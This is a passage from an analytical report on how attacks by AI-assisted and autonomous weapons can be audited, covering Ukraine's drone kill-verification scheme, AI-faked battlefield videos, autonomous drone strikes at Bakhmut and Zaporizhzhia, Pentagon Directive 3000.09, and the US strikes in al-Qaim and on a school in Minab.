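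They also make the totals harder to compare over time. Ukrainian units reported just over 18,000 soldiers "eliminated" by drones in September 2025, the month in which the reward doubled. By December the total was 34,544, though that may include other weapons. Ukraine may have hit many more Russians in those months, since bare trees give soldiers less cover. But the scheme also grew from 95 drone units in August to around 400 by November, so more of the hits would have reached DELTA even if the fighting had not changed.

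### Forged video

Crews in this scheme must support their kill claims with video, not just a number reported by radio, and video was hard to fake until recently. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) gives reason to doubt that video will remain reliable evidence. Between 1 June and 30 August 2026, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the front line, found at least 35 videos that Russian units and bloggers appeared to have altered with AI. Commercial detection software flagged at least ten of them as altered, with high confidence.

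These videos supported false claims about territory. Typically, someone had added a soldier with a Russian flag to real drone footage of a village that Russia had not captured. ISW thinks a few bloggers and units acted on their own initiative. Some units may have wanted to convince the public, and others may have wanted to convince their commanders that they had met a deadline.

The evidence for the second motive is suggestive but limited. A Russian source claimed in July that a general had dismissed the commander of the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment and one of his battalion commanders after the unit published a fake video from the village of Bilyi Kolodiaz. A blogger suggested that the original footage came from a private chat used by the unit's commander and that someone altered it later, so it is unclear who made the fake. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to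 fake territorial gains* quotes a pro-war Russian channel as saying that, in another case, a commander had hidden lost ground from his superiors by sending them flag videos, until one showed a soldier whose legs did not touch the ground.

The military analyst Rob Lee reported a further dismissal in December, according to NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). The regiment's commander had allegedly presented altered videos as proof of advances that never happened. ISW could not independently verify the report, according to Glavred's *Командира полка РФ уволили из-за ИИ-видео с вымышленными успехами на фронте*.

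The fakes can pass one of the most common checks on war footage, in which investigators compare the buildings and roads in a video with satellite images to find where it was filmed. The location matches because the village is real and only the soldier is fake. Analysts caught the Bilyi Kolodiaz video because the man in it was about three metres wide and then vanished. Such mistakes may soon disappear. Ruslan Leviev, who leads a group of open-source investigators, warns that AI can already produce video without visible flaws in the right conditions, according to Adevărul's *Cum îl manipulează generalii ruși pe Putin*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report.

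In December 2025 DeepState, a Ukrainian group that monitors the front, made a similar accusation against a Ukrainian assault regiment, saying it had published a photograph from the city of Pokrovsk that was altered to replace Russian soldiers with Ukrainian ones. Katola (2026) reported in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* that in November 2026 ISW identified a suspected fake closer to a kill claim, a clip of a supposed Russian artillery strike in the town of Druzhkivka.

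None of these cases involved ePoints, and the Kyiv analysts would be harder to fool than readers of a blog. A false claim would need two videos that agree on the place, the light and the position of the body. If the drone's live video had passed through DELTA, an analyst could also compare the uploaded file with the stream, though officials who have explained the scheme have not mentioned this comparison. A dishonest crew might not need AI, since it could submit real footage of somebody else's strike or of its own from an earlier day.

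### Training software on verified hits

Fedorov's ministry says the videos also form a dataset of verified combat, which Ukraine and its partners use to train AI models. The announcement did not name the models. If they include programs that recognise targets, as Avengers does, the scheme creates a loop in which crews attack, analysts label the results, engineers train software on the labels, and the software points out new targets to the crews.

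Such labels are valuable because an analyst who has watched a tank burn from two angles knows more about it than someone who labels a single picture. But the selection of videos also shapes what the software learns. Most of the videos show things that crews attacked, so there will be few examples of a farmer whom a pilot recognised and left alone, unless somebody collects and labels that footage separately. The point values also affect the mixture, because pilots who passed over infantry to wait for vehicles would have sent in fewer videos of infantry.

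Errors that analysts miss can also enter the training data for the program's next version. In a hypothetical example, a program marks 1,000 shapes as soldiers, but 50 are really civilians or animals. Crews attack all of them. The analysts notice 20 of the mistakes and accept the other 980 claims, 30 of which are false. Engineers then train the next version on 980 videos labelled "soldier", about 3% of them wrongly. If they test it on videos held back from the same collection, it will score well for repeating the analysts' mistakes, much as Lavender would have scored well when checkers compared it with outdated files. To find those errors, the engineers would need test videos that other people had labelled using other evidence, such as prisoner records or a visit to the site.

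## Drones that attacked without a radio link: Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Analysts in Kyiv can check a drone hit because at least one camera sent back video of it. A drone that flies without a radio link sends back nothing, and if it explodes on impact, it usually destroys the data stored on its computer. Two attacks by such drones have become public. A developer has acknowledged that the drones used near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, chose their own targets, but there is little evidence of what they hit. Investigators had to work out from wreckage how the drone that struck the city of Zaporizhzhia had chosen its target, though the names of the dead are known.

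### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described the Bakhmut attack to New Scientist at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London. He said that about two years earlier a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres and after ten minutes switched to what he called "Terminator mode", according to Watson's *Ukraine*, a Swiss report in German. They then searched an area and attacked what they recognised. The unit had no connection to the drones and received no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reported that pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

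Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but was not at the test. The Ukrainian military did not answer New Scientist's questions. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls official confirmation unlikely, because Ukraine maintains that it fields no such weapons. Kokhanovskyy's account is somewhat more credible because it embarrasses his own government. But he makes drones, and his statement to New Scientist that everything they found in the area would be dead also works as advertising.

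Even if he described the test accurately, its result was inferred from what pilots saw when they flew over afterwards. They could see bodies and a truck, but not what had hit them. Artillery, mines and piloted drones also kill people at the front, and some of the bodies may have been there before the launch.

How much this matters depends on how long the pilots waited. Suppose other weapons killed an average of one soldier a day in the area the quadcopters searched. The chance that one of those deaths occurred between the attack and the pilots' arrival would be about 8% if they arrived after two hours and about 63% if they arrived after a full day. A reconnaissance flight just before the launch would have let the pilots exclude older bodies. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Watson mentions such a flight or gives the length of the delay.

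The pilots could also have missed bodies under trees or in dugouts. If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, about seven of the ten quadcopters are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, failed to explode, hit the same truck again, or hit something that the pilots didn't find. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, pointed out that drones sent to attack anything in an area could hit friendly troops or civilians. Watson doubts that the drones could distinguish friends from enemies.

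The drones probably killed someone, since the unit sent ten of them to hunt where it expected to find Russian soldiers. But no record links any particular drone to a death, so an engineer could not calculate how often the software had worked. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that drones are more effective with people in control, since Ukraine did not repeat it. That may be right, but Ukraine also bans AI in the final stage of targeting, and the unit may have stopped because it couldn't tell how well the drones had done.

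The reported result became more definite as other outlets repeated the story. Two days after the story appeared, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said that two Russian soldiers had been killed, though it added "if true". Watson translated "a couple" as "ein paar", which means "a few". An AI-generated entry in an incident database, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), called the attack the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. The many reports now available all rely on the account of one man who wasn't present at the attack.

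### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian Molniya drones, cheap plywood aircraft that explode on impact, approached Zaporizhzhia. Operators had sent one towards a petrol station, but it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider named the three people killed as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

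The death toll rose after the attack. The Ukrainian site KP.UA first reported one woman dead and ten people injured. By that evening, the regional emergency service had counted two dead and nine injured, according to the site Holovne v Ukraini. Both reports add up to 11 people, so one of the injured had probably died. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that both men died later of their wounds. The attack took place in a city under Ukrainian control, so rescuers and doctors could record those later deaths, which no drone could have done. This makes the count much more reliable than the one from Bakhmut.

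### What investigators read in the wreckage

It was harder to establish that nobody had been steering the drone. According to ZN.UA, a Ukrainian newspaper, Ukrainian air defence commanders first assumed this because Molniyas that had struck the city had no antennas and carried small Nvidia computers. Investigators later found more evidence, the newspaper reported. The *New York Times* published the evidence in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) is the fullest summary of it in English.

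| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody steered the drones by radio | Whether they flew to a point fixed before launch |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could analyse camera images on board | Whether it did so to navigate, to choose targets or both |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way without satellites | How it chose what to hit |
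| Categories of object in the code | The software could pick out targets of those types | What it picked on 6 July |

The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody piloted the drone by radio, but a person could still have chosen its target. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, has warned that Russia is testing a Molniya that its pilot controls through a glass fibre, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Such a drone would emit no radio signal, though investigators would probably have noticed the fibre. A drone could also compare the ground with stored images and dive on a point that somebody chose before launch. Beskrestnov was cautious about an earlier Molniya that had only a camera and a computer, saying that its navigation and attack might become fully autonomous in the near future, according to Levytska (2026),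 in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*.

The object categories are therefore the most important finding, because neither a drone that dives on a fixed point nor an ordinary Molniya needs them. CSIS, an American think tank, explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the ordinary Molniya's operator selects a target and the software follows a moving patch of contrast without identifying it.

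But software may recognise an object without attacking it. ZN.UA gives "river" as an example of a category that autonomous systems learn, and a river is more useful as a landmark than as a target. To know what a drone would attack, an investigator needs the code that determines which categories trigger a dive. Ukrainian experts say the code specified which kinds of object to attack. They are probably well placed to know, but they work for a country at war with the drone's makers, so a neutral expert would want to see the code.

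Ukrainian officials showed *New York Times* reporters two Molniyas that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The evidence about that drone rests mainly on the word of officials, who say its computer survived and was unencrypted. Its software was probably similar to that of the other two, but it may have differed, because Russia had been testing these drones in the area since May and engineers often change software during a test.

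In an earlier case, in May 2025, seven Russian V2U drones left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked, according to CSIS. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones, but an operator could have redirected them. By CSIS's own account, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried mobile-phone modems, and those without modems came from October and November.

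For Zaporizhzhia, there is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, fairly good evidence that it could choose a target, and weak evidence of what it chose. Experts think it was aiming for propane tanks, because its software could recognise them and there were tanks at the station. Meduza's summary mentions maps and code from the drone's computer, but no stored image or detection from the final seconds.

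### A log that would leave out the dead

If the drone had kept a complete decision log and the log had survived, its last entries might record a propane tank, a confidence score and the start of a dive. An auditor who counted the intended targets would find one missed attack on a tank and no deaths. The count would omit the three people because the software had not selected them and may never have detected them.

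A flying error probably killed them, not a recognition error. Engineers could test the recognition software on thousands of pictures of propane tanks and find no fault, and the next drone would be just as likely to hit an apartment building. They would need the drone's flight path and its estimate of its own height to find the fault. An auditor counting deaths would start where the drone exploded and look for casualties there, whatever its target had been.

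Investigators can also learn something about who was responsible without the log. People had chosen the petrol station as a target, and the attack fits a wider campaign. A regional official quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Last gas station between Kharkiv, Poltava destroyed as Russian attacks kill 9* (2026) said Russia had destroyed around 200 petrol stations in Ukraine, 80 of them in the Kharkiv region. A prosecutor could ask who ordered those attacks, and on what grounds, without knowing which tank a particular drone selected.

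Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Earlier cases may have gone undocumented. Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has died, because the drones may not transmit any data and Russia controls the territory.

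### Keeping secrets from the enemy and the auditor

Ukrainian investigators learned this much because some of the drones failed to explode and their computers were unencrypted. Russia has good military reasons to keep Ukrainians from reading the data. If they can see the terrain images, they may work out the drones' routes. If they know the target categories, they can cover the propane tanks or build decoys.

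Encryption would prevent this, but it would also make the log harder to audit. A drone can encrypt its log with a public key, which cannot decrypt it, while the matching private key stays at headquarters. Enemy engineers who recover the drone then cannot read the log. Headquarters could read it, but usually has no copy because the drone came down on the other side of the front. After a war, an international investigator might get the log from one side and the key from the other, if the drone's owner agreed to hand over the key.

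The same method doesn't work for the maps and the target-recognition software, because the drone must read them in flight and so has to carry the key. This gives its makers a reason to rig the drone to destroy its computer instead. Beskrestnov said a Molniya intercepted over Zaporizhzhia had a separate circuit that would set off an explosion when somebody opened the top cover. Such a device can kill an investigator as well as destroy the evidence.

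Small Wars Journal argues that drones without a data link make violations harder to verify and easier to deny, because they may leave no operator logs or video. The Zaporizhzhia investigation is a partial exception, but it depended on carelessness that Russia can correct. People who recover these drones also have reasons to keep quiet about them. When Beskrestnov warned about the new Molniya, he said the Ukrainian military would look for countermeasures quietly.

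Wreckage forensics would be hard to scale up even if every drone were readable. Beskrestnov said in July that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*. If each wreck took one specialist a seven-hour day, the work would need more than 1,300 full-time specialists. His number may be too high, since CSIS gives about 2,200 launches of the main Molniya model in September 2025. Even that many would occupy about 100 people, and some of the covers they opened would be booby-trapped.

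### Getting a record back

The owner of a drone could avoid relying on wreckage by having it transmit its log in a short burst late in the flight. A compressed image and a few lines of data might come to 50 kilobytes, which a modest radio link of one megabit per second could send in under half a second, leaving the defenders little time to react. Storing more data on board would not solve the problem, which is getting the data out before the drone explodes. The Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reported that Ukrainian intelligence found a 128-gigabyte drive in a V2U, enough for more than 50 hours of video at ordinary quality.

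Because the earth curves, a burst from a drone 20 metres above flat ground can reach a ten-metre mast only up to about 30 kilometres away, and a Molniya can fly 40 kilometres. A relay aircraft at 300 metres would extend the range to about 90 kilometres, but jamming, the main reason militaries remove the link, could still block the signal. If the Zaporizhzhia drone had been programmed to transmit just before it reached the tanks, it would have hit the wall before sending anything. Transmitting every few seconds would fix that, but it would make the drone much easier to detect.

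A second drone could film the attack from a distance. Near Bakhmut, this would have shown which quadcopter struck the truck and whether the soldiers were alive beforehand. The observer wouldn't need a radio link if it could return with its recording. CSIS describes a reconnaissance version of the V2U that carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute so its owners can recover it. Ten quadcopters that spread out might need several observers, each of which the enemy could shoot down. The footage would be good evidence of what the drones hit, and Ukraine's points scheme already accepts such footage, but it would not show why the software chose a target.

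The simplest remedy is to keep a record at the launch site. Before take-off, the unit would save the software version, target categories, maps, search area, time limit and the name of the officer who approved them. The file could be tamper-evident. Because it stays at the launch site, the drone transmits nothing extra and the enemy cannot recover the record from the wreckage. The record would not show what happened in the air, and its value depends on how specific the order was. For example, it would not identify the target if the operator had told the drone to fly in a certain direction until it saw the first warehouse, an option Beskrestnov described in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

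A file kept by the unit, recording each drone's search area, launch time and target categories, would settle much of what is unknown about Bakhmut. From the search area and launch time, an investigator could check where Ukrainian troops had been and which other weapons had fired there that day. The target categories would show whether the software distinguished soldiers from other people. Keeping the file with the unit would also avoid militaries' reasonable objections that radio bursts expose their drones and that observers are expensive. If the Ukrainian unit kept such a file in 2024, its army could still check Kokhanovskyy's account.

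## Rules that require auditable weapons, and US strikes whose records leave out the software

Saving a file at the launch site would be easy for a drone unit, but a busy unit may not do it unless ordered to. The Pentagon has had a written rule on auditing autonomous weapons since January 2023. Two American attacks that killed civilians, one in Iraq in 2024 and one in Iran in 2026, give some idea of how much such a rule achieves.

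### "Auditable by relevant personnel"

In one line of Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the harm a mistaken attack could do. Scharre (2023), of the American think tank CNAS, notes that this line was added in 2023. The first version of the directive dates from 2012, the year deep learning took off. Deep-learning programs learn from examples, and it is often hard to explain why they produced a particular result.

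The wording follows the traceability principle, one of five ethical principles for AI that the defense secretary adopted in February 2020. It calls for staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". Most of these are records of how engineers built the software, so a manufacturer could keep all of them even if the weapon stored nothing about what it attacked or why.

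Other parts of the directive come closer to requiring a log. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that somebody will monitor changes in where and how troops use it. The Pentagon's testing office must also set standards for collecting data on weapons in service. But the main purpose of these rules is to help decide when a weapon needs fixing or more testing. Engineers can often decide that from totals, but an investigator needs the record of a single attack.

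The directive leaves four things open that would matter to that investigator:

- how long anyone must keep a log;
- who reviews it, since "relevant personnel" could mean the officer who launched the weapon or the company that made it;
- whether the reviewer has to be independent of the unit;
- what happens to a unit that keeps no log or refuses to hand it over.

Officials can settle such details in manuals and contracts, some of them classified, so their absence from a general policy is not necessarily a flaw. But a unit could delete every log after 30 days without breaking any rule in the directive.

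The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only proposes targets, such as Maven, even if that software heavily influences an attack. But the traceability principle applies to all of the department's AI, including Maven.

An emergency waiver of the senior reviews doesn't lift the auditing requirement, but it skips the reviews in which senior officials would ask whether a weapon complies with the ethical principles. The U.S. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to tell Congress about such waivers.

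### The update ordered in 2026

The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published its argument about the directive's definitions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the policy as relatively obscure until Trump's order made it central to an argument over military AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and a new version could keep, strengthen or drop the line on auditing.

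Congress should learn of any change even if the public does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the defense secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days and give the reasons. The secretary must also report to them every year through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

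The memorandum gives some hints about the update. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and does not list traceable or auditable. But it defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct the system, which would be hard without some kind of log.

The traceability principle seems to still be in place so far. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects against six tenets in a 2021 memo that grew out of the earlier ethical principles. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials surveyed said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously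 monitor their system after deployment.

The ten projects reviewed cannot represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The more lasting problem may be that the tenets come from a memo and not from a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out.

### What a commander should have known

When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, prosecutors may consider charging the commander. To establish command responsibility, they must prove that subordinates committed a crime, that the commander had effective control over them, and that the commander knew or should have known about the crime. Proving the crime is difficult when software chose the target. A weapon cannot commit a crime, and the officer who launched it may not have committed one either, because an honest mistake is generally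 not a war crime.

Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, doubts that commanders can control an autonomous weapon the way they control soldiers. But Mako argues that a commander who deploys a weapon with serious and foreseeable targeting defects can be liable for war crimes. The two points are compatible if the commander is liable for their own decision to use a defective weapon.

Legal standards differ on when a commander "should have known" about a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, covers commanders who should have known "owing to the circumstances at the time". Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, commanders must have had information that should have led them to conclude that a crime was happening. In 2001 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test in the Čelebići case, which concerned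 a prison camp. The judges held that available information could count against a commander who never read it, but that a commander is not liable merely for failing to look for information.

That ruling is hard to apply to decision logs. A commander with a million log entries on a server arguably has the information available, but an engineer might need several days to find a warning in them. If courts treated every stored entry as something the commander knew, commanders would be legally safest keeping no logs.

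A more sensible test is what the commander did once there was a reason to look. In a hypothetical case, a brigade's drones make 500 attacks in a week and its staff can review the logs of only 50. One of the other 450 logs contains an image of a farmer whose spade the software labelled as a rifle. A court would probably not blame the commander for missing it. Then a village council reports three dead farmers, and a technician warns that the same software version confuses tools with weapons. The commander now has good reason to pull the logs for that version and stop using it near farms until somebody has read them. If the staff can't read any faster, the commander can launch fewer drones.

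States must also investigate war crimes their own forces may have committed, and prosecute suspects when the evidence supports it. This duty does not cover every civilian death, because an attack may lawfully kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. American forces must report and investigate an incident when they have credible information about a possible violation. If a log is missing, an investigation may never begin, because the log may have been the only source of that information. Logs can also clear an officer by showing that the weapon gave false information.

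### "No way of knowing" in al-Qaim

On 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked seven sites in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a deadly attack on US personnel in Jordan. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that US officials accepted that they had killed him by mistake and sent a letter of condolence.

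The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024) reported that machine-learning programs had helped to narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes that day. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, described the programs' role later that month.

Airwars and The Independent connected these statements two years later. If software helped select the target in al-Qaim, al-Rawi appeared to be the first civilian the US military had acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike. Central Command replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike had used AI. An expert told The Independent that this raised "every red flag I can think of".

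On 10 March 2026, the two organisations published the reply, in which Central Command answered a question about one strike. Hehir (2026) soon described it less precisely in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writing that the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, had said it was impossible to determine whether the department had used AI in strikes that led to civilian deaths in Iraq.

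A record may exist despite this reply, since a spokesperson may lack access to classified files or prefer not to search them. Moore had said in Bloomberg's *US used AI to help find Middle East targets for airstrikes* (2024) that a person checked the result of every step involving AI. If so, somebody probably knew at the time whether software had contributed to this target. By 2026, either nobody had a record of it or the spokesperson could not or would not consult one.

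Central Command could give this answer without clearly violating the traceability principle, which concerns methods, data sources and design documents. Staff might understand thoroughly how Maven works and still be unable to list the strikes it influenced. A yes-or-no entry in each target's file would have let Central Command answer the journalists' question.

The US military admitted in December 2024 that its strikes on 2 February had killed two civilians, but it did not say whether they died in Iraq or Syria. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* names al-Rawi and Sattar al-Jughaifi as reported killed in al-Qaim. Most sources said that neither man belonged to an armed group, but one had listed both as martyrs of a militia brigade. Airwars therefore included them only in its maximum estimate of civilian deaths.

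Without knowing which strikes used the software, nobody can properly test whether it makes strikes safer. Supporters of AI targeting expect it to reduce mistakes. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the military's early use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The headline makes the stronger claim that civilian harm increased. Any rise after the software arrived could also be due to a change in the pace of strikes or the kind of target. Comparing similar strikes with and without the software would be much more informative, but that requires a record of which strikes used it, which Central Command said it could not provide.

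### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

The 86-second figure measures the pace of the attacks, not the time anyone spent checking a target. Central Command had reviewed targets before the war, and many analysts can work at once. Working around the clock on that first day, 100 analysts could have spent almost two and a half hours on each target. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether that happened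 in Iran depends on how many people were checking targets and when they started, which the 86-second figure doesn't include.

Accounts also differ on how much the software contributed. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, contained Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. An auditor reading one of these justifications would need to know that software had written it and whether a lawyer had read it.

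### The school in Minab

One of the first-day strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died. Later reports put the number of children killed at 123 or an estimated 120, and a UN-backed mission put the total death toll at more than 150. The figures differ partly because some cover only children.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built to separate them, sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

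Early accounts blamed people. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former officials who pointed to outdated information that human analysts had supplied to Maven. In the same article, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, warned that staff could come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut human review short.

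An internal Pentagon investigation later found that something similar had happened, according to a Bloomberg account that Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarised in September 2026. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it had not done so for the school. The Decoder summarised earlier findings from the Los Angeles Times and the New York Times, and together these reports describe the failure in fairly detailed terms.

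| Reported fault | Kind of fault | Where an investigator could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the site were seven years old | Old data | Image dates in the target file |
| An analyst's 2019 note about the site never reached the target database | Unconnected software | A search of both systems |
| Staff reviewed the building several times and nobody updated its entry | Human error | The database's history of reviews and edits |
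| Staff relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence | Human error in using software | Interviews and training material |
| The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets | Command decision | Orders and planning schedules |

The March and September accounts are therefore compatible. People made the mistakes, but some of them did so by trusting Maven to perform a check. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That may be correct, since a program can work as designed on false information, in which case a replay would have shown no fault.

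Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Some targeting experts would also like software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps. This could help because the map comes from outside the military's own files. But the check would be only as accurate as the map, and staff who trusted Maven too much might also trust the check too much.

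The military's targeting doctrine already included a human check for this problem, an optional step called "target vetting" in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it in the opening strikes of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the school.

The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the finding does not bind anyone. A prosecutor would have to establish what particular officers knew. That could be hard, because the military had a 2019 note that the building had changed, but the commander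 who approved the strike may have had no practical way to see it. That would make the commander's ignorance easier to excuse than that of whoever left the two systems unconnected, especially as the GAO had warned in 2020 of long-standing deficiencies in the database project.

Investigators spent months examining the attack in Minab, which killed more than a hundred children and prompted questions from more than 160 members of Congress. They learned a good deal about how staff had used the software. No one seems to have investigated the death of one student in al-Qaim as thoroughly.

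### Fewer people to check

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon office responsible for standards for data collection after fielding. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The remaining 46 people can still write standards, but they will have less time to check whether hundreds of AI projects follow them.

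The Pentagon also planned in early 2025 to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was set up to help commands prevent and investigate civilian harm. It is unclear how much of that work continues, but officials involved in the Minab investigation mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff among the circumstances of the strike. In June 2026 Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on fielding autonomous weapons, had anyone dedicated to analysing civilian harm.

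The office that teaches the department about responsible AI is also understaffed. In 2023 it received permission to hire ten people, but it had filled only three posts by February 2026. The GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 does contain new material on reducing civilian harm and acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. But the Pentagon has not released the document, and the only public version dates from 2018, so an outside investigator cannot compare a strike with the procedure staff were supposed to follow.

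### Britain and the UN talks

British policy has much the same strength and weakness as the American directive. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI principles require that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. A more detailed 2024 policy makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations apply the principles. Neither document gives an outside investigator the right to see the log of an attack.

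Britain's record of counting civilian deaths is a poor basis for such an audit. It reported killing or injuring more than 4,000 fighters in its air campaign against Islamic State, and has acknowledged killing one civilian. If even one in a hundred of the people recorded as fighters was a civilian, about 40 civilian casualties have gone unacknowledged. British crews may have been unusually careful, but the survey by Khan and Gopal in Iraq gives good reason to suspect that an air force that reviews its own strikes mainly from above will miss some civilian casualties.

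Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons and must operate them within a responsible chain of command. The principles do not mention logs. Several governments have since argued that weapons should be traceable, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack, but this has not led to a binding rule.

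On 21 November 2026 the governments agreed to start drafting international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write the text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The decision did not require anyone to keep logs or open them to investigators, though the experts could propose such a requirement.

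### Whether existing law is enough

The United States argues that the existing law of war is sufficient as long as states review the legality of new weapons before using them. There is a reasonable case for this, since the law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon and requires attackers to take feasible precautions. Mako adds that, even without a new treaty, the threat of command responsibility gives officers a reason to examine how reliable their weapons are. New rules could also become outdated quickly because the technology changes every few months.

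Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules, objects that the law judges each attack separately. If a strike that kills ten civilians can be lawful, a force that carries out 1,000 such strikes in a day could kill 10,000 civilians without breaking the law. This is a serious argument about how many deaths the law should permit, but perfect logs of all 1,000 strikes would not resolve it.

The law obliges states to investigate but does not specify which machine records they must preserve for the investigators, which is the more relevant weakness for auditing. Victims are even worse off. Mako notes that state immunity blocks many of their compensation claims, and that they may be unable to obtain evidence when a system's design and training data are classified.

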